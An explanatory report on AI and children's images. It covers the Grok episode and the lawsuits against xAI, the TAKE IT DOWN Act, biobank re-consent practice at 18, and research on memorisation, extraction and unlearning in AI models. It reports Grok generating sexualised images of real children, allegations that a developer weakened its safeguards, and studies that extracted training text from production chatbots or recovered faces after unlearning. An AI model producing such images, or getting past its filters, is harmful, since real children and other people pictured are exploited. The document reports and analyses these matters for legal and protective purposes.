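Online services usually make uploaders promise that they have the right to share what they upload, but they don't ask the child or check whether the person uploading a child's picture is a parent, a grandparent or a stranger. Unless the uploader changes the default setting, the company may also train on the picture. COPPA does not apply when an adult uploads the picture.

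NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported in July that, in its tests, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused to put a person in a photograph into a bikini, and the free version of Grok returned an error. A few months earlier, Grok had complied with such requests.

### What happened with Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), works inside his social network X. From late 2025 into early 2026, people used it to alter many photographs to show women and children in bikinis or less. NPR names Indonesia, Malaysia and the UK among the countries that responded with investigations and temporary bans.

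The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. At least 23,000 of them, about one every 41 seconds, appeared to show children. The group judged age by appearance, so this count may include invented children and adults who look young. Not all sexualised images are illegal.

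On 14 January Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. His statement does not directly contradict the estimate, since a picture can sexualise a child without showing nudity. He also suggested that users were mainly responsible and said that Grok would refuse illegal requests. Techdirt noted in July that police had since arrested several people for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X itself reported them. Those reports make it hard to maintain that the number is zero.

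### The lawsuits over altered photographs

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the allegations in the lawsuits against xAI are true. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause a case brought by adult women or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That ruling did not decide whether the women's allegations were true.

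Three young women sued xAI in March on behalf of everyone in the United States whose real childhood pictures Grok had turned into sexualised images. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) are relying on an anti-trafficking law, California law and Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation claim damages. The lawyers added two plaintiffs in July, and CyberScoop reports their accounts in *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*.

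One plaintiff, a girl from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a single photograph of her at 11 and traded them online. She alleges that xAI sent the national child-protection clearing house only the original photograph, and did not answer when investigators asked for the generated images and for data that would have identified him sooner. The stepfather died two days after his arrest, so no criminal trial will test her account. The other plaintiff says a classmate's adult relative made abusive images of her from a photograph of her eighth-grade graduation. Authorities charged him, but she says much of the material is still online.

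Both accounts began with a photograph that any family might have, and in one of them the child's stepfather, who lived in the home, uploaded it. A refusal by the generator would have stopped him. Rules about who may upload a picture would not have, because he could have passed any check that asked for an adult in the household.

The amended suit also names Stability AI, which released the first Stable Diffusion models for anyone to download. The plaintiffs allege that the company knew the models had learned from abuse material, weakened its safeguards after users complained, and so supplied the basis for "nudify" apps, which alter photographs of clothed people to make them look naked. Researchers have established that the LAION-5B dataset linked to such material, but what Stability AI knew, and when, is still only alleged.

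xAI blames its users. In July it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as the first case of its kind. Such a user is plainly at fault, but that does not settle whether xAI should have built a tool that refused him, and a court could hold both responsible.

### The survivors' claim about training

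On 26 August a woman whose abuser had photographed her as a small child filed a suit alleging that xAI trained Grok on images of her and that Grok then generated new abusive images of her. The original images have circulated since at least the early 2000s, and the FBI still notifies her when they turn up. The proposed class would have thousands of members. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, she also alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own abusive output. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

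CyberScoop describes two pieces of inconclusive evidence for the training claim. One is that known hashes (digital fingerprints) of her images have shown up in pictures that users made with Grok and spread on X. But a newly generated picture would have a new hash, so a match suggests that someone uploaded or lightly altered an old image. A match would be strong evidence that X was carrying the material, but it would not show that Grok had learned from it.

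Second, Grok's terms treat whatever people post on X as training material, and the plaintiffs infer from this that xAI must have used abuse images posted there. But a company that is allowed to train on posts can still filter them first, so it matters whether xAI did. An adult woman alleges in a separate suit that xAI skipped the standard filtering its competitors use (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). If she is right, the survivors' claim is much more plausible. xAI's records should show what it filtered, and the survivors can demand them if their case goes forward.

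The survivor is seeking damages, limits on what Grok can generate, and an order that xAI destroy all the abuse material it allegedly generated, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). Destroying that material would not change the model.

### School photographs

The graduation photograph in the July complaint is the kind of picture that schools put online every year. On 28 July 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety commissioner, advised schools to review how they share images. According to Human Rights Watch, the regulator had received more than 100 reports between January and March about anonymous accounts that misused pictures from official school websites and social media pages to target schools and staff. The reports concern staff as well as pupils, so the figure doesn't show how many children were affected.

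The advice is sensible, because a school can act before anyone copies a picture. It could put its galleries behind a parents' login, or choose photographs taken from too far away to show faces clearly. Either would give the school less publicity. The consent forms that parents sign at enrolment should also warn that strangers can run a child's photo through an image generator, which is not clear from "we may use your child's photo on our website".

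### What the law forbids whatever a parent says

American law already made it a crime to produce or share sexual images of children. In May 2025 Congress added the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries", meaning AI fakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the offences involving minors lack the consent requirement that applies to adults. For a fake, prosecutors have to prove different things in each case:

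| What prosecutors must prove | Adult in the picture | Minor in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The person did not consent to publication | Yes | No |
| The person had not shown the same thing voluntarily in public | Yes | No |
| The picture is not a matter of public concern | Yes | No |
| Publication was meant to cause harm, or did | Yes | No |
| The publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the person, or to cause sexual arousal | No | Yes |

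Permission from a parent or the child is therefore no defence. The intent requirement protects ordinary families, because a father who posts a picture of his baby in the bath has none of the purposes in the last row. There are also exceptions for law enforcement and for legitimate medical, scientific or educational uses.

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to the Justice Department. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison (404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The sentence covered all his crimes, so it does not show what sentence publishing a forgery alone would carry.

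### What platforms must do, and how it has worked

The Act's duties for platforms took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026, when the FTC (2026) began enforcing them. They apply to public sites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Each must offer a way to request removal and, within 48 hours of a valid request, take down the image and any identical copies it knows of. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation. The request must come from the person pictured or someone they authorise, which should let a teenager act alone when a parent is the problem.

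Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that, of 16 platforms checked around the deadline, all except Apple had some way to report a fake. Bluesky's was open only to people with an account, which is an obstacle for a child whose picture someone else has posted. A form also does not guarantee removal. When researchers tested X's reporting system in 2024, before the Act existed, X left up the fakes they had flagged.

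Outsiders cannot easily tell whether platforms now do better, because the Act does not require them to publish figures. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, asks them in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* to do so voluntarily, with separate numbers for minors. She also identifies two gaps in the Act that matter for the Grok cases. A generator can quickly make many different pictures of the same child, and the family has to find and report each one. The Act's definition of an intimate image also excludes swimwear pictures, so it would not cover many of the altered photographs in the Grok episode.

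Pfefferkorn worries mainly that platforms will remove too much, because they have little time, risk large fines and face no liability for taking down lawful material in good faith, while people who send false requests face no penalty. She fears this will harm sex workers, transgender people and political speech. Her objection is strong for pictures of adults but weaker for pictures of children, since nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping a sexual image of a real child online, although a platform may still misjudge someone's age.

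On 20 May the FTC (2026) sent warning letters, which are not formal findings, to 12 companies that operate nudify services. It objected that the companies gave victims no way to request removal, which is an oddly minor complaint. The Act does not ban the tools, so a nudify service could apparently resolve this complaint by adding a request form, although other laws still apply to what it produces.

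Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology itself, with a $500,000 fine for each image. xAI sued in July to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemns Grok's conduct but thinks xAI has a good case because the ban is far too broad. A ban limited to pictures of identifiable children would probably be much easier to defend, since American courts have long denied free speech protection to sexual images of real children.

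By June, the government had also seized two websites that spread AI-generated sexual images, according to the campaign group NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). The large platforms had received reminder letters. In September the FTC told people, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline. A report may lead to a fine, but the Act gives the victim no right to sue. NCOSE supports the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue people who distribute such images.

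### Uses that no consent should authorise

Parental consent protects children when a parent can weigh a benefit to the child against a risk. A sexual image offers the child no benefit, and the adult who consents may be the abuser, as the Wyoming girl alleges of her stepfather. The ban should therefore apply regardless of consent. The actors' union agreement takes this approach to minors' replicas, and TikTok's removal form covers explicit fakes whether or not the person is thought to have agreed.

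The same rule should cover sexualised pictures that fall short of the Act's definition, including most edits that undress a real child down to swimwear. The drawback would be small. A mother who wants a generated beach scene of her toddler for a holiday card might be refused and have to take a photograph instead. Asking again at 18 should make no difference either, because the picture would still show a child.

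Consent is equally irrelevant to training on abuse images, since no parent could lawfully have given it and the survivors were never asked. Developers can check their data against hash lists kept by child-protection organisations, as LAION eventually did, and a company that doesn't has no good excuse.

Parents should still decide whether to make an ordinary AI portrait of their child. They know whether their daughter will laugh at a picture of herself as an astronaut or hate it, and they can delete it if she hates it. A grandparent or family friend should ask them first. Children's own opinions should count for more as they get older, and if a 12-year-old doesn't want her face in a chatbot, that is reason enough to leave it out.

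A generator can make the family's picture without training on the uploaded portrait, and the family cannot undo that training later. A parent who accepts a chatbot's general terms has hardly considered this use of the portrait. Companies should leave children's faces out of training unless a parent separately agrees, much as COPPA now requires separate consent before a company passes a child's data to others for AI training. Children should be easier to detect in these portraits than in the web pictures that Kireev and colleagues tested, because they are close up and facing the camera. If the software mistakes a young-looking adult for a child, the company loses one photograph from its training data.

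## Asking again at eighteen: what paediatric biobanks found

Even if a parent thinks carefully before letting a company train AI on a child's photograph, the child may disagree at 18. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. With parents' permission, hospitals and universities store children's blood, tissue and health records in collections called biobanks, and often keep using them after the children grow up. The NO FAKES Act would automatically end a child's replica licence at 18, but many medical studies contact participants at that age and ask whether they want to stay in.

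### Permission and assent

According to HHS, the US health department, whose rules cover the research it supports, a child cannot give informed consent. A parent gives permission instead, and a child who is capable of assent gives that too. Assent means "affirmative agreement", not just a failure to object. An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that approves studies, judges whether the children are mature enough to assent. Both parents normally have to agree to some riskier studies that offer the child no direct benefit.

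When a board requires assent, a child's refusal prevails even if the parents have said yes. The board can waive assent, for example when a study offers a sick child an important treatment available only through the research. COPPA and New York's law on photo releases give children no such veto.

Babies cannot assent, and an older child's assent may be heavily influenced by their parents. Kasperbauer and Halverson (2021), in *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, describe a study that found no significant difference between people aged 12 to 24 in their capacity to decide about joining a biobank. But in other studies, parents dominated the conversation, while teenagers mostly asked minor practical questions. Anderson, Iampieri and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Consenting Pediatric Research Participants as Legal Adulthood Approaches*, interviewed 13 teenagers whose parents had enrolled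 them in SPARK, a large American autism study. Most did not know they were taking part, but were willing to continue once they found out.

### What the rules require at 18

HHS does not accept a parent's permission and a child's assent as a substitute for an adult's consent. When participants reach the age of majority, researchers must get their consent to keep examining or questioning them. Researchers also need consent to keep analysing stored samples or data if they can readily identify the person. NIH, the government's medical research agency, follows this rule at its own hospital.

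Boston Children's Hospital's *Consent Guidance When Turning the Age of Majority* (2024) tells researchers to collect nothing more from a participant who has turned 18 until that person consents. If the new adult lacks the capacity to consent, a legally appointed guardian must make a new decision. This will happen often in some studies. Of the 46 parents Anderson and colleagues interviewed, 15 definitely planned to become their child's guardian and 20 were unsure.

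An IRB can waive the new consent. Kasperbauer and Halverson list the conditions:

- The research carries no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine check-up.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable data or samples, they could not practicably use unidentifiable ones.
- The waiver does not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
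- Where appropriate, participants receive further information afterwards.

Whether a board waives consent depends largely on whether it considers asking again practicable. The Boston board generally considers it impracticable when parents agreed to put their child's samples in a biobank, or data in a database, and the researchers need nothing more from the participant. In principle the new adult has a right to decide, but the waiver often removes that right for stored samples, the nearest medical equivalent of photographs in a training dataset.

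Research on anonymised samples needs neither consent nor a waiver, because it does not legally count as research on a person. In 2015 the US government proposed requiring consent for these samples too. Kasperbauer and Halverson explain that the proposals would also have made re-consent compulsory and forced biobanks to destroy the samples of people who did not give it. The government dropped the proposals, largely because it would have been difficult to contact so many people.

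Removing donors' names does not always make their samples anonymous. Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2016), in *When Children Become Adults*, doubt that anyone can make biological material completely anonymous. Most biobanks also keep a code that links each sample to its donor, because samples are more useful to researchers when they come with health information. Cutting the link can also disadvantage the donor, since nobody can then find the sample to withdraw it or tell the donor about a worrying result.

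### How many people answered

The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC) recruited pregnant women in and around Bristol, England, who were due to give birth between April 1991 and December 1992, and has followed their children from birth. The children gave assent from the age of nine, and a parent also had to consent until they were 16. When they were 18, the study posted them a pack asking them to enrol in their own right and to let it use their health and other official records. *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response* gives the results for 12,385 of them. By the cut-off date, 24.4% had agreed to the use of their health records, 3% had refused and 71.9% had not replied.

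Boyd, Tilling and colleagues (2015), in *Professionally designed information materials and telephone reminders improved consent response rates*, ran a randomised trial within this campaign to test ways of getting more replies. They chose people who had recently taken part in the study. Of these, 41% returned the form, and nearly all of those agreed to re-enrol. The researchers had evidence of non-delivery in only 48 of 1,998 cases, so wrong addresses probably explain little of the non-response.

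The form asked about each kind of record separately. Of those who returned it, 92% let the study use their health records and 84% their financial records. An AI company could likewise ask separately about keeping a recording, training on it and cloning the voice.

A much smaller study had similar results. The Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry collects data on children who receive proton radiotherapy, a cancer treatment, at specialist centres often far from home. According to *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry*, 28 participants at Massachusetts General Hospital had reached adulthood by December 2016. Staff had to try three times to get each person's consent, and 20 never responded. The registry originally removed people who did not respond, but the hospital's IRB changed the rule so that they stay enrolled unless they opt out.

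Both studies had reasonably recent contact details. For comparison, *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* describes an attempt to ask adults from three earlier lung cancer studies for permission to put their data in a shared genetic database. The researchers could not find 37% of them, and another 14% said they would return the form but never did.

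| Study | People asked or sought | Agreed | Answered but did not agree | No decision | Data of those who gave no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALSPAC, whole campaign | 12,385 | 3,027 | 371 | 8,987 (82 sent incomplete forms) | Kept, and linked to official records |
| ALSPAC, trial with recent participants | 1,950 | 772 | 34 | 1,144 | As above |
| Proton registry | 28 | 6 | 2 | 20 | Removed at first, later kept |
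| Lung cancer studies (adults) | 1,833 | 775 | 98 | 960 (678 not found) | Left out of the shared database |

In every row, people who gave no decision outnumber those who answered without agreeing by roughly ten to one or more, so the rule for silence affects the size of a collection far more than refusals do. *Psychotic experiences and disorders in adolescents and young adults* describes ALSPAC's rule: staff tried to link everyone's records except those of people who objected or had not been sent the materials. The records of 9,680 people were available for the study, about three times as many as had agreed by the earlier cut-off date.

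Hospital biobanks differ widely in what they do when participants turn 18. The Precision Link Biobank had 4,900 participants, four in five under 18, when its staff described it in *Development of the Precision Link Biobank at Boston Children's Hospital*. Kasperbauer and Halverson reported in 2021 that it asked everyone for consent again at 18 and allowed no new research on the samples of those it could not reach. That is stricter than the hospital's 2024 guidance requires. Vanderbilt University's biobank keeps samples indefinitely unless a parent, or the participant at 18, withdraws them.

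Most hospitals in eMERGE, an American genetics network, removed the identifying details and kept the sample if they could not reach a participant at eighteen. One hospital asked participants aged 13 to 17 to tick a box saying whether it should keep or destroy their samples if it could not reach them later. If it could not reach someone who had been under 13, it discarded the sample. The tick box seems a good solution for teenagers, because it records their own wishes while the hospital is still in contact with them.

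Sending participants information without requiring a reply is simpler than asking them to consent again. Norway's MoBa study, which includes about 114,500 children, sends them information about their rights and how to withdraw when they turn 18, according to *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*. Many biobanks do less. *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan* found that about 70% of the people involved with biobanks there thought re-consent was necessary, but only 25% of the biobanks practised it.

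### What young people want

Most surveys find that young people would like to be asked for their consent. Among 102 young people in north-east England, 76.5% preferred to give consent again once they were mature enough, according to *Biobanking and consenting to research*. Nearly three-quarters had not heard of biobanking before. Kasperbauer and Halverson describe an Australian survey of 30 adults who had donated to a cancer biobank as children. Most had forgotten doing so, but 18 supported asking donors for consent again.

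People's answers change when they are asked what researchers should do if they can't reach the donor. Of 211 adolescents surveyed in British Columbia, 55% thought it important to ask again at majority, and 54% would let research continue if attempts to ask failed. Their parents were more cautious, as 67% thought it important to ask again and 47% would let research continue. An older American survey of 1,186 adult patients found less support for asking again, with 54% opposed. Only 26% objected to continued use when contact failed.

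In the United Kingdom, researchers who link a child's study data to national medical records on a parent's consent must stop at 16 unless the young person agrees. In *Opinions on contributing data to research studies*, Kearsley-Fleet, Leslie and colleagues (2026) asked adults who had arthritis as children whether researchers should be able to continue without asking. Half were happy with this or assumed it already happened, and 45% wanted to decide for themselves. Only 57 people took part, mostly women over 45, and the researchers reached them through charities, patients and social media.

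People who fill in surveys about research probably like research more than those who ignore letters about it, so these results may overstate goodwill among the majority who did not reply. The surveys also concern medical studies, and some of the arthritis patients worried that researchers might sell their data to others. The answers are weak evidence of how respondents would feel if a company trained a commercial voice model on their childhood recordings.

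### Choosing what silence means

Giesbertz and colleagues set out four policies. They also object to the word "re-consent", because the child never consented. The table shows each policy applied to the ALSPAC campaign, with incomplete forms counted as no answer.

| Policy | What the biobank does | People kept | People removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin opt-out | Contacts nobody, but lets people withdraw | 12,385, less any who find out and object | Only those |
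| Thick opt-out | Contacts people and keeps them unless they refuse | 12,014 | 371 |
| Best-effort opt-in | Asks for consent, but keeps those who cannot be found or do not answer | 12,014 | 371 |
| Strict opt-in | Asks for consent and destroys everything else | 3,027 | 9,358 |

The second and third policies produce the same numbers, but Giesbertz and colleagues prefer the second because it is clearer. Someone who receives a request for consent may reasonably think that ignoring it counts as refusing. Under a thick opt-out, the biobank must make people aware that they are in the collection, tell them enough about it, and give them a real chance to object.

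Whether to keep or remove people who do not answer depends on what they would have said. Of the 3,398 people who gave ALSPAC a clear answer, 89% agreed and 11% refused. If the other 8,987 felt the same way, keeping them all would go against the wishes of about 980 people, while removing them all would lose about 8,000 willing participants.

On these figures, strict opt-in is the better policy only if using one person's data against their wishes is more than eight times as bad as losing one willing participant. The ratio falls if the people who didn't reply were less willing than those who did. If a third of them would have refused, it drops to two, and if half would have refused, it drops to one.

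When researchers use health records under an ethics board's supervision, it seems reasonable to keep people's records unless they refuse, because the research may help other patients and the risk to each person is usually small. Giesbertz and colleagues would reserve strict opt-in for cases with higher risks, a greater chance of offending someone's values, or commercial interests. An AI replica of a child's voice fits all three. If a company wrongly treats silence as consent, people may hear the child's voice saying things that the person, now an adult, never agreed to, whereas wrongly treating silence as refusal means the company has to hire someone else or ask again.

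AI training on a stored recording falls between these cases, since people might never recognise the child in the result. But the training is usually commercial, and few parents or children would have expected it. A company could stop using the recording but keep it for a while, so that someone who replies late can still agree. It should not use this as an excuse to store the recording indefinitely.

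### Cost, bias and intrusion

Boyd and colleagues estimated that asking 10,000 people by sending plain packs with a postcard reminder would cost £22,010 at 2011 prices, or about £2.20 per person. Replacing the postcard with a phone call raised that to about £2.70. These costs are low, but the study already had people's addresses and phone numbers, and the estimate excluded the cost of keeping in touch for 18 years. Kasperbauer and Halverson note a proposal that public funders pay for tracking systems if they want to make re-consent compulsory.

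In the ALSPAC trial, people who answered were more often female, white and better educated than those who did not, and less often from poor families. Excluding people who did not answer would make the research less reliable for groups it already represents poorly. This is a strong argument against strict opt-in, and a reason to ask more persistently. Phone reminders outperformed postcards by 11.7 percentage points among people with few good school grades, and by 3.5 points among the rest. Speaking to the young person directly worked best, but leaving a message with a parent also helped.

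Some people may not want to hear from a study they joined as children, particularly if it reminds them of a serious illness. Giesbertz and colleagues answer that cancer survivors may be eager to help, and that researchers can make contact less of a surprise by telling families early on to expect it. ALSPAC received no complaints about its trial, but its participants had known the study all their lives. Kearsley-Fleet and colleagues warn that people may mistake a genuine message for a scam and ignore it. An unexpected email from an AI company about someone's childhood photographs would look very much like a scam.

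In *Reconsidering the Need for Reconsent at 18* (2018), Berkman, Howard and Wendler reject the view that researchers must even try to get consent for continued research on stored samples. Relias Media's *Does Use of Biospecimens From Children Require Reconsent When They Are Adults?* reports that they find it odd that someone who gave a sample once should remain a research subject indefinitely. Kasperbauer and Halverson describe another of the paper's arguments, that if the aim is to respect people's autonomy, researchers should perhaps ask for consent repeatedly throughout people's lives, which would be a heavy burden.

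Singling out 18 makes sense, however, because people enrolled as babies have never had the chance to say no that adult donors had. Anderson and colleagues report that other ethicists take a middle position, calling re-consent "preferable but not obligatory". One proposal in the Kasperbauer and Halverson review varies the rule by age at enrolment. A biobank could keep the samples of people who joined after the age of 12 if three attempts to reach them failed, but would need a definite yes from those who joined earlier. Under such a rule, a company that got no reply to three emails could keep a 16-year-old's essay but could not go on using a toddler's photograph.

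Researchers' interests can also discourage them from asking. In interviews for *From consent to participatory governance*, a 2026 study of research with donated cell lines, some participants considered it risky to contact donors because they might withdraw. None knew of a standard procedure for asking again. An AI company with a valuable dataset would have the same motive, probably a stronger one.

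### What AI datasets lack

ALSPAC could ask 12,385 people because it knew who they were and where they lived. LAION has no contact details for the people pictured, and even a caption naming a child and a preschool would seldom let it reach that person 15 years later.

A biobank can also find a donor's sample by its code and withdraw it. A scraped dataset has nothing that connects all the pictures of one person. To link them, a developer would have to run face recognition on billions of photographs, including those of children, which would invade their privacy more than the original collection did. Without those links, if someone learned of one picture and objected, the others would stay in the dataset.

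American research rules make this worse because they require new consent only when researchers can readily identify the person, so a developer that knows less about the children in its data has a weaker duty to ask them. A company that scrapes photos could argue that it does not know whose face is in a picture, although the person's friends would recognise it at once.

The third missing condition is an outside body to decide when asking is impracticable. HHS rules do not generally apply to a company that trains AI with its own money, so no IRB would review its reasons for not asking. A university was involved in LAION-5B, but its ethics office concluded that the work needed no review. If companies had to ask people at 18 but could grant themselves waivers, most would probably decide that asking was impracticable.

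Some AI data come directly from children rather than from scraping. Amazon's children's profiles link a birth date to recordings, and Meta can tell which posts its users made as minors if they gave a true age. School software and companies that pay for recordings of children usually keep similar records. These companies could ask for consent at 18 at little cost, but there would be no independent body to check how they did it. A child's profile may include only a parent's email address, so the company would need to get the young person's own address before the parent's account closed.

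Keeping a child's contact details for years conflicts with COPPA's limit on how long companies may retain children's data. A company that deletes a five-year-old's recordings after two years doesn't have to find that person at 18. Asking again makes more sense for material that someone has a good reason to keep, such as a performer's recordings or a research collection.

Even a well-run system cannot undo earlier uses. BC Children's Hospital in Vancouver lets families remove samples from its biobank at any time, but it cannot retrieve those it has already given to scientists. A refusal at 18 would likewise not affect models an AI company had already trained.

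## Taking a person's data out of a trained model

An AI company can easily delete a child's photographs, but it can't easily remove what its model learned from them. Suppose a family photo app trained an image generator on its customers' albums, including childhood pictures of a woman that her parents uploaded. When she turns 18, the company asks for her consent and she refuses. Besides deleting the files, the company has five options, listed here from weakest to strongest.

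| What the company does | What this achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her photographs out of future training | New models learn nothing from them | The current model, unchanged |
| Blocks outputs | The service refuses requests for her name or face | Everything the model learned, behind a filter |
| Approximate unlearning: adjusts the weights so that the model stops producing her | The model usually no longer produces her face | Possibly traces that somebody could recover |
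| Exact unlearning: trains the model again without her photographs | The new model has learned nothing from them, if the company found every copy | Copies of the old model that other people downloaded |
| Destroys the model | The company can no longer use or sell it | Copies that other people downloaded |

Meta promises people who object roughly the weakest of these, which is to leave their data out of future training. Even that promise can achieve little, because developers often build a new version by continuing to train an old one. The new version keeps whatever the old one learned from her pictures unless the company trains it from scratch.

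Blocking ranks low because it doesn't change the weights, but unlike retraining, it can stop people from making a replica of her from an uploaded photograph. However, the company has to keep her name or a numerical template of her face to recognise her, and she may not want it to have that. If the company has published the weights, people who run their own copy can leave out the filter.

Removing a child's data is simplest when the company built a separate model for that child, such as the cloned voice of a talking doll, because it can delete that model without affecting any other product.

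### How much a model memorises

Whether the stronger options are worth their cost depends partly on how much a model keeps of a single example. Researchers say a model has memorised an example if it gives that example an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the example.

In the best-known test on images, researchers gave Stable Diffusion selected prompts and generated 500 pictures for each, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025). They confirmed 94 copies of training images, or 109 when they also judged near-copies by eye, according to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026). They recovered 1,280 images from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. Most of the thousand-odd extracted images that Hong and colleagues cite therefore came from models trained on tens of thousands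 of pictures rather than billions.

Pictures that were duplicated many times in the training data were easier to extract, and removing the duplicates helped. In theory, developers could go further with differentially private training, which limits each picture's influence on the weights and adds random noise. But the survey reports that even one of these two steps on its own made training these image models fail.

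Extraction methods are also improving. *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steered the generator towards pictures that a classifier guessed were in the training data, and extracted hundreds of images from models trained on standard research datasets. A company that tests its model today cannot be sure that nobody will extract more from it in ten years.

*Hubble* (2025) measured how well language models memorise text by planting passages in their training data. Its main experiment compared eight models, half of them trained with the planted passages. The models had one or eight billion weights, and their training data contained 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The experiment showed that a model memorises a passage less well when the rest of its training data is larger, an effect called dilution. This helps a child who has only one essay in a very large collection.

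A language model can sometimes complete a passage correctly by guessing, without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it could produce the next ten tokens exactly. It succeeded for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of similar passages it had never seen, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. Likewise, a chatbot that correctly completes a family's sentence about their daughter may only have guessed a common school name.

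A failed extraction doesn't prove that the data is gone from a model either. Cooper and colleagues found that a passage from a book could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 even if the model's chance of producing it was as low as 10<sup>-27</sup>, which is far too low for anyone to get it out by asking repeatedly. They would therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that a model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts. That is a sensible measure of exposure, and close to the test European regulators use to decide whether a model contains personal data.

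Filters on commercial products reduce the risk that someone will extract training data, but they don't remove it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to output varying amounts of text from books. A pupil's essay is probably harder to extract, because it seldom appears on the web as many times as a well-known book.

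### Whose face a model knows

A family will mostly want to know whether typing their child's name into an image generator produces the child's face. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests this without a photograph of the person. It took the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from film stars to obscure figures, and asked four image models for four pictures of each. A model that has learned a person's face produces four faces that resemble one another, while a model that hasn't produces different people who fit the name.

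For comparison, the researchers invented a similar name for each person, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. On Stable Diffusion XL, their method distinguished real names from invented ones 79% of the time, and 90% of the time for the more famous half of the people. Guessing would score 50%. For the least famous tenth, the method did about as well as guessing on all four models.

If models don't recognise lesser-known public figures by name, they are unlikely to recognise a child from one school photograph. That inference is weaker for a child whose parents constantly post pictures of her under her own name. The test also works only by name, so it would miss a face that the model learned from pictures captioned "girl with puppy". Still, a family could run the test without uploading a photograph, and a company could use it to check whether unlearning had worked.

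### Testing whether unlearning worked

*eval-unlearn* (2026), a public benchmark for image generators, covers several kinds of approximate unlearning. Some methods train the model a little further so that a person's name no longer produces their face. Others directly calculate a change to particular weights, or leave the weights alone and steer the model as it generates. The benchmark uses nine measures, including how completely a method removes something, whether a determined user can bring it back, and how well the model still draws everything else.

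*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a test of training an image model to stop depicting particular celebrities. The researchers generated 64 pictures of each celebrity, such as Brad Pitt, and edited each picture to show an unspecified man instead. They trained the model on these pairs, then gave it 64 new prompts containing the celebrity's name and used face-recognition software to count how often the celebrity still appeared.

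Even after a perfect score on such a test, the model might still produce pictures of him. If it made one picture per prompt and the software recognised him in none of the 64, he could still appear in up to 4.6% of all pictures, or about one in 22, at the 95% confidence level. The software is also designed to recognise celebrities, so this test would not work for an unknown woman.

Removing a name does not help with generators that take a face as their input. *PIU* (2026) changes one of these, Arc2Face, so that the numerical description of one person's face generates a different person's face. The researchers report that this suppressed the person's face while other faces stayed realistic. But to use this method, a company needs the face of the person who wants to be forgotten.

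Removed faces can also come back. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) describes an experiment on a version of Stable Diffusion that could draw two particular people. The researchers erased one of them from the model, then attacked it as an outsider might, using public photographs of that person but neither the original training pictures nor the prompt that the unlearning had targeted. Existing unlearning methods were less secure against this attack than a new method the researchers had designed to leave fewer traces.

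A stalker or a former classmate might well have such photographs. But with enough of them, anyone can teach an openly available image model a new face, whether or not the model was originally trained on images of that person. A fair test therefore has to run the same attack on a model that never trained on her images, much as Cooper and colleagues compare training passages with unseen ones. Only the difference between the two results shows what the unlearning failed to remove.

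Unlearning can fail to remove its target fully, and it can also damage unrelated content. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) compared methods for removing painting styles and objects. At least four existing methods removed the target incompletely and at least five badly damaged unrelated content, with one method doing both. The paper's new method reportedly avoided both problems, but that result covers styles and objects, not people.

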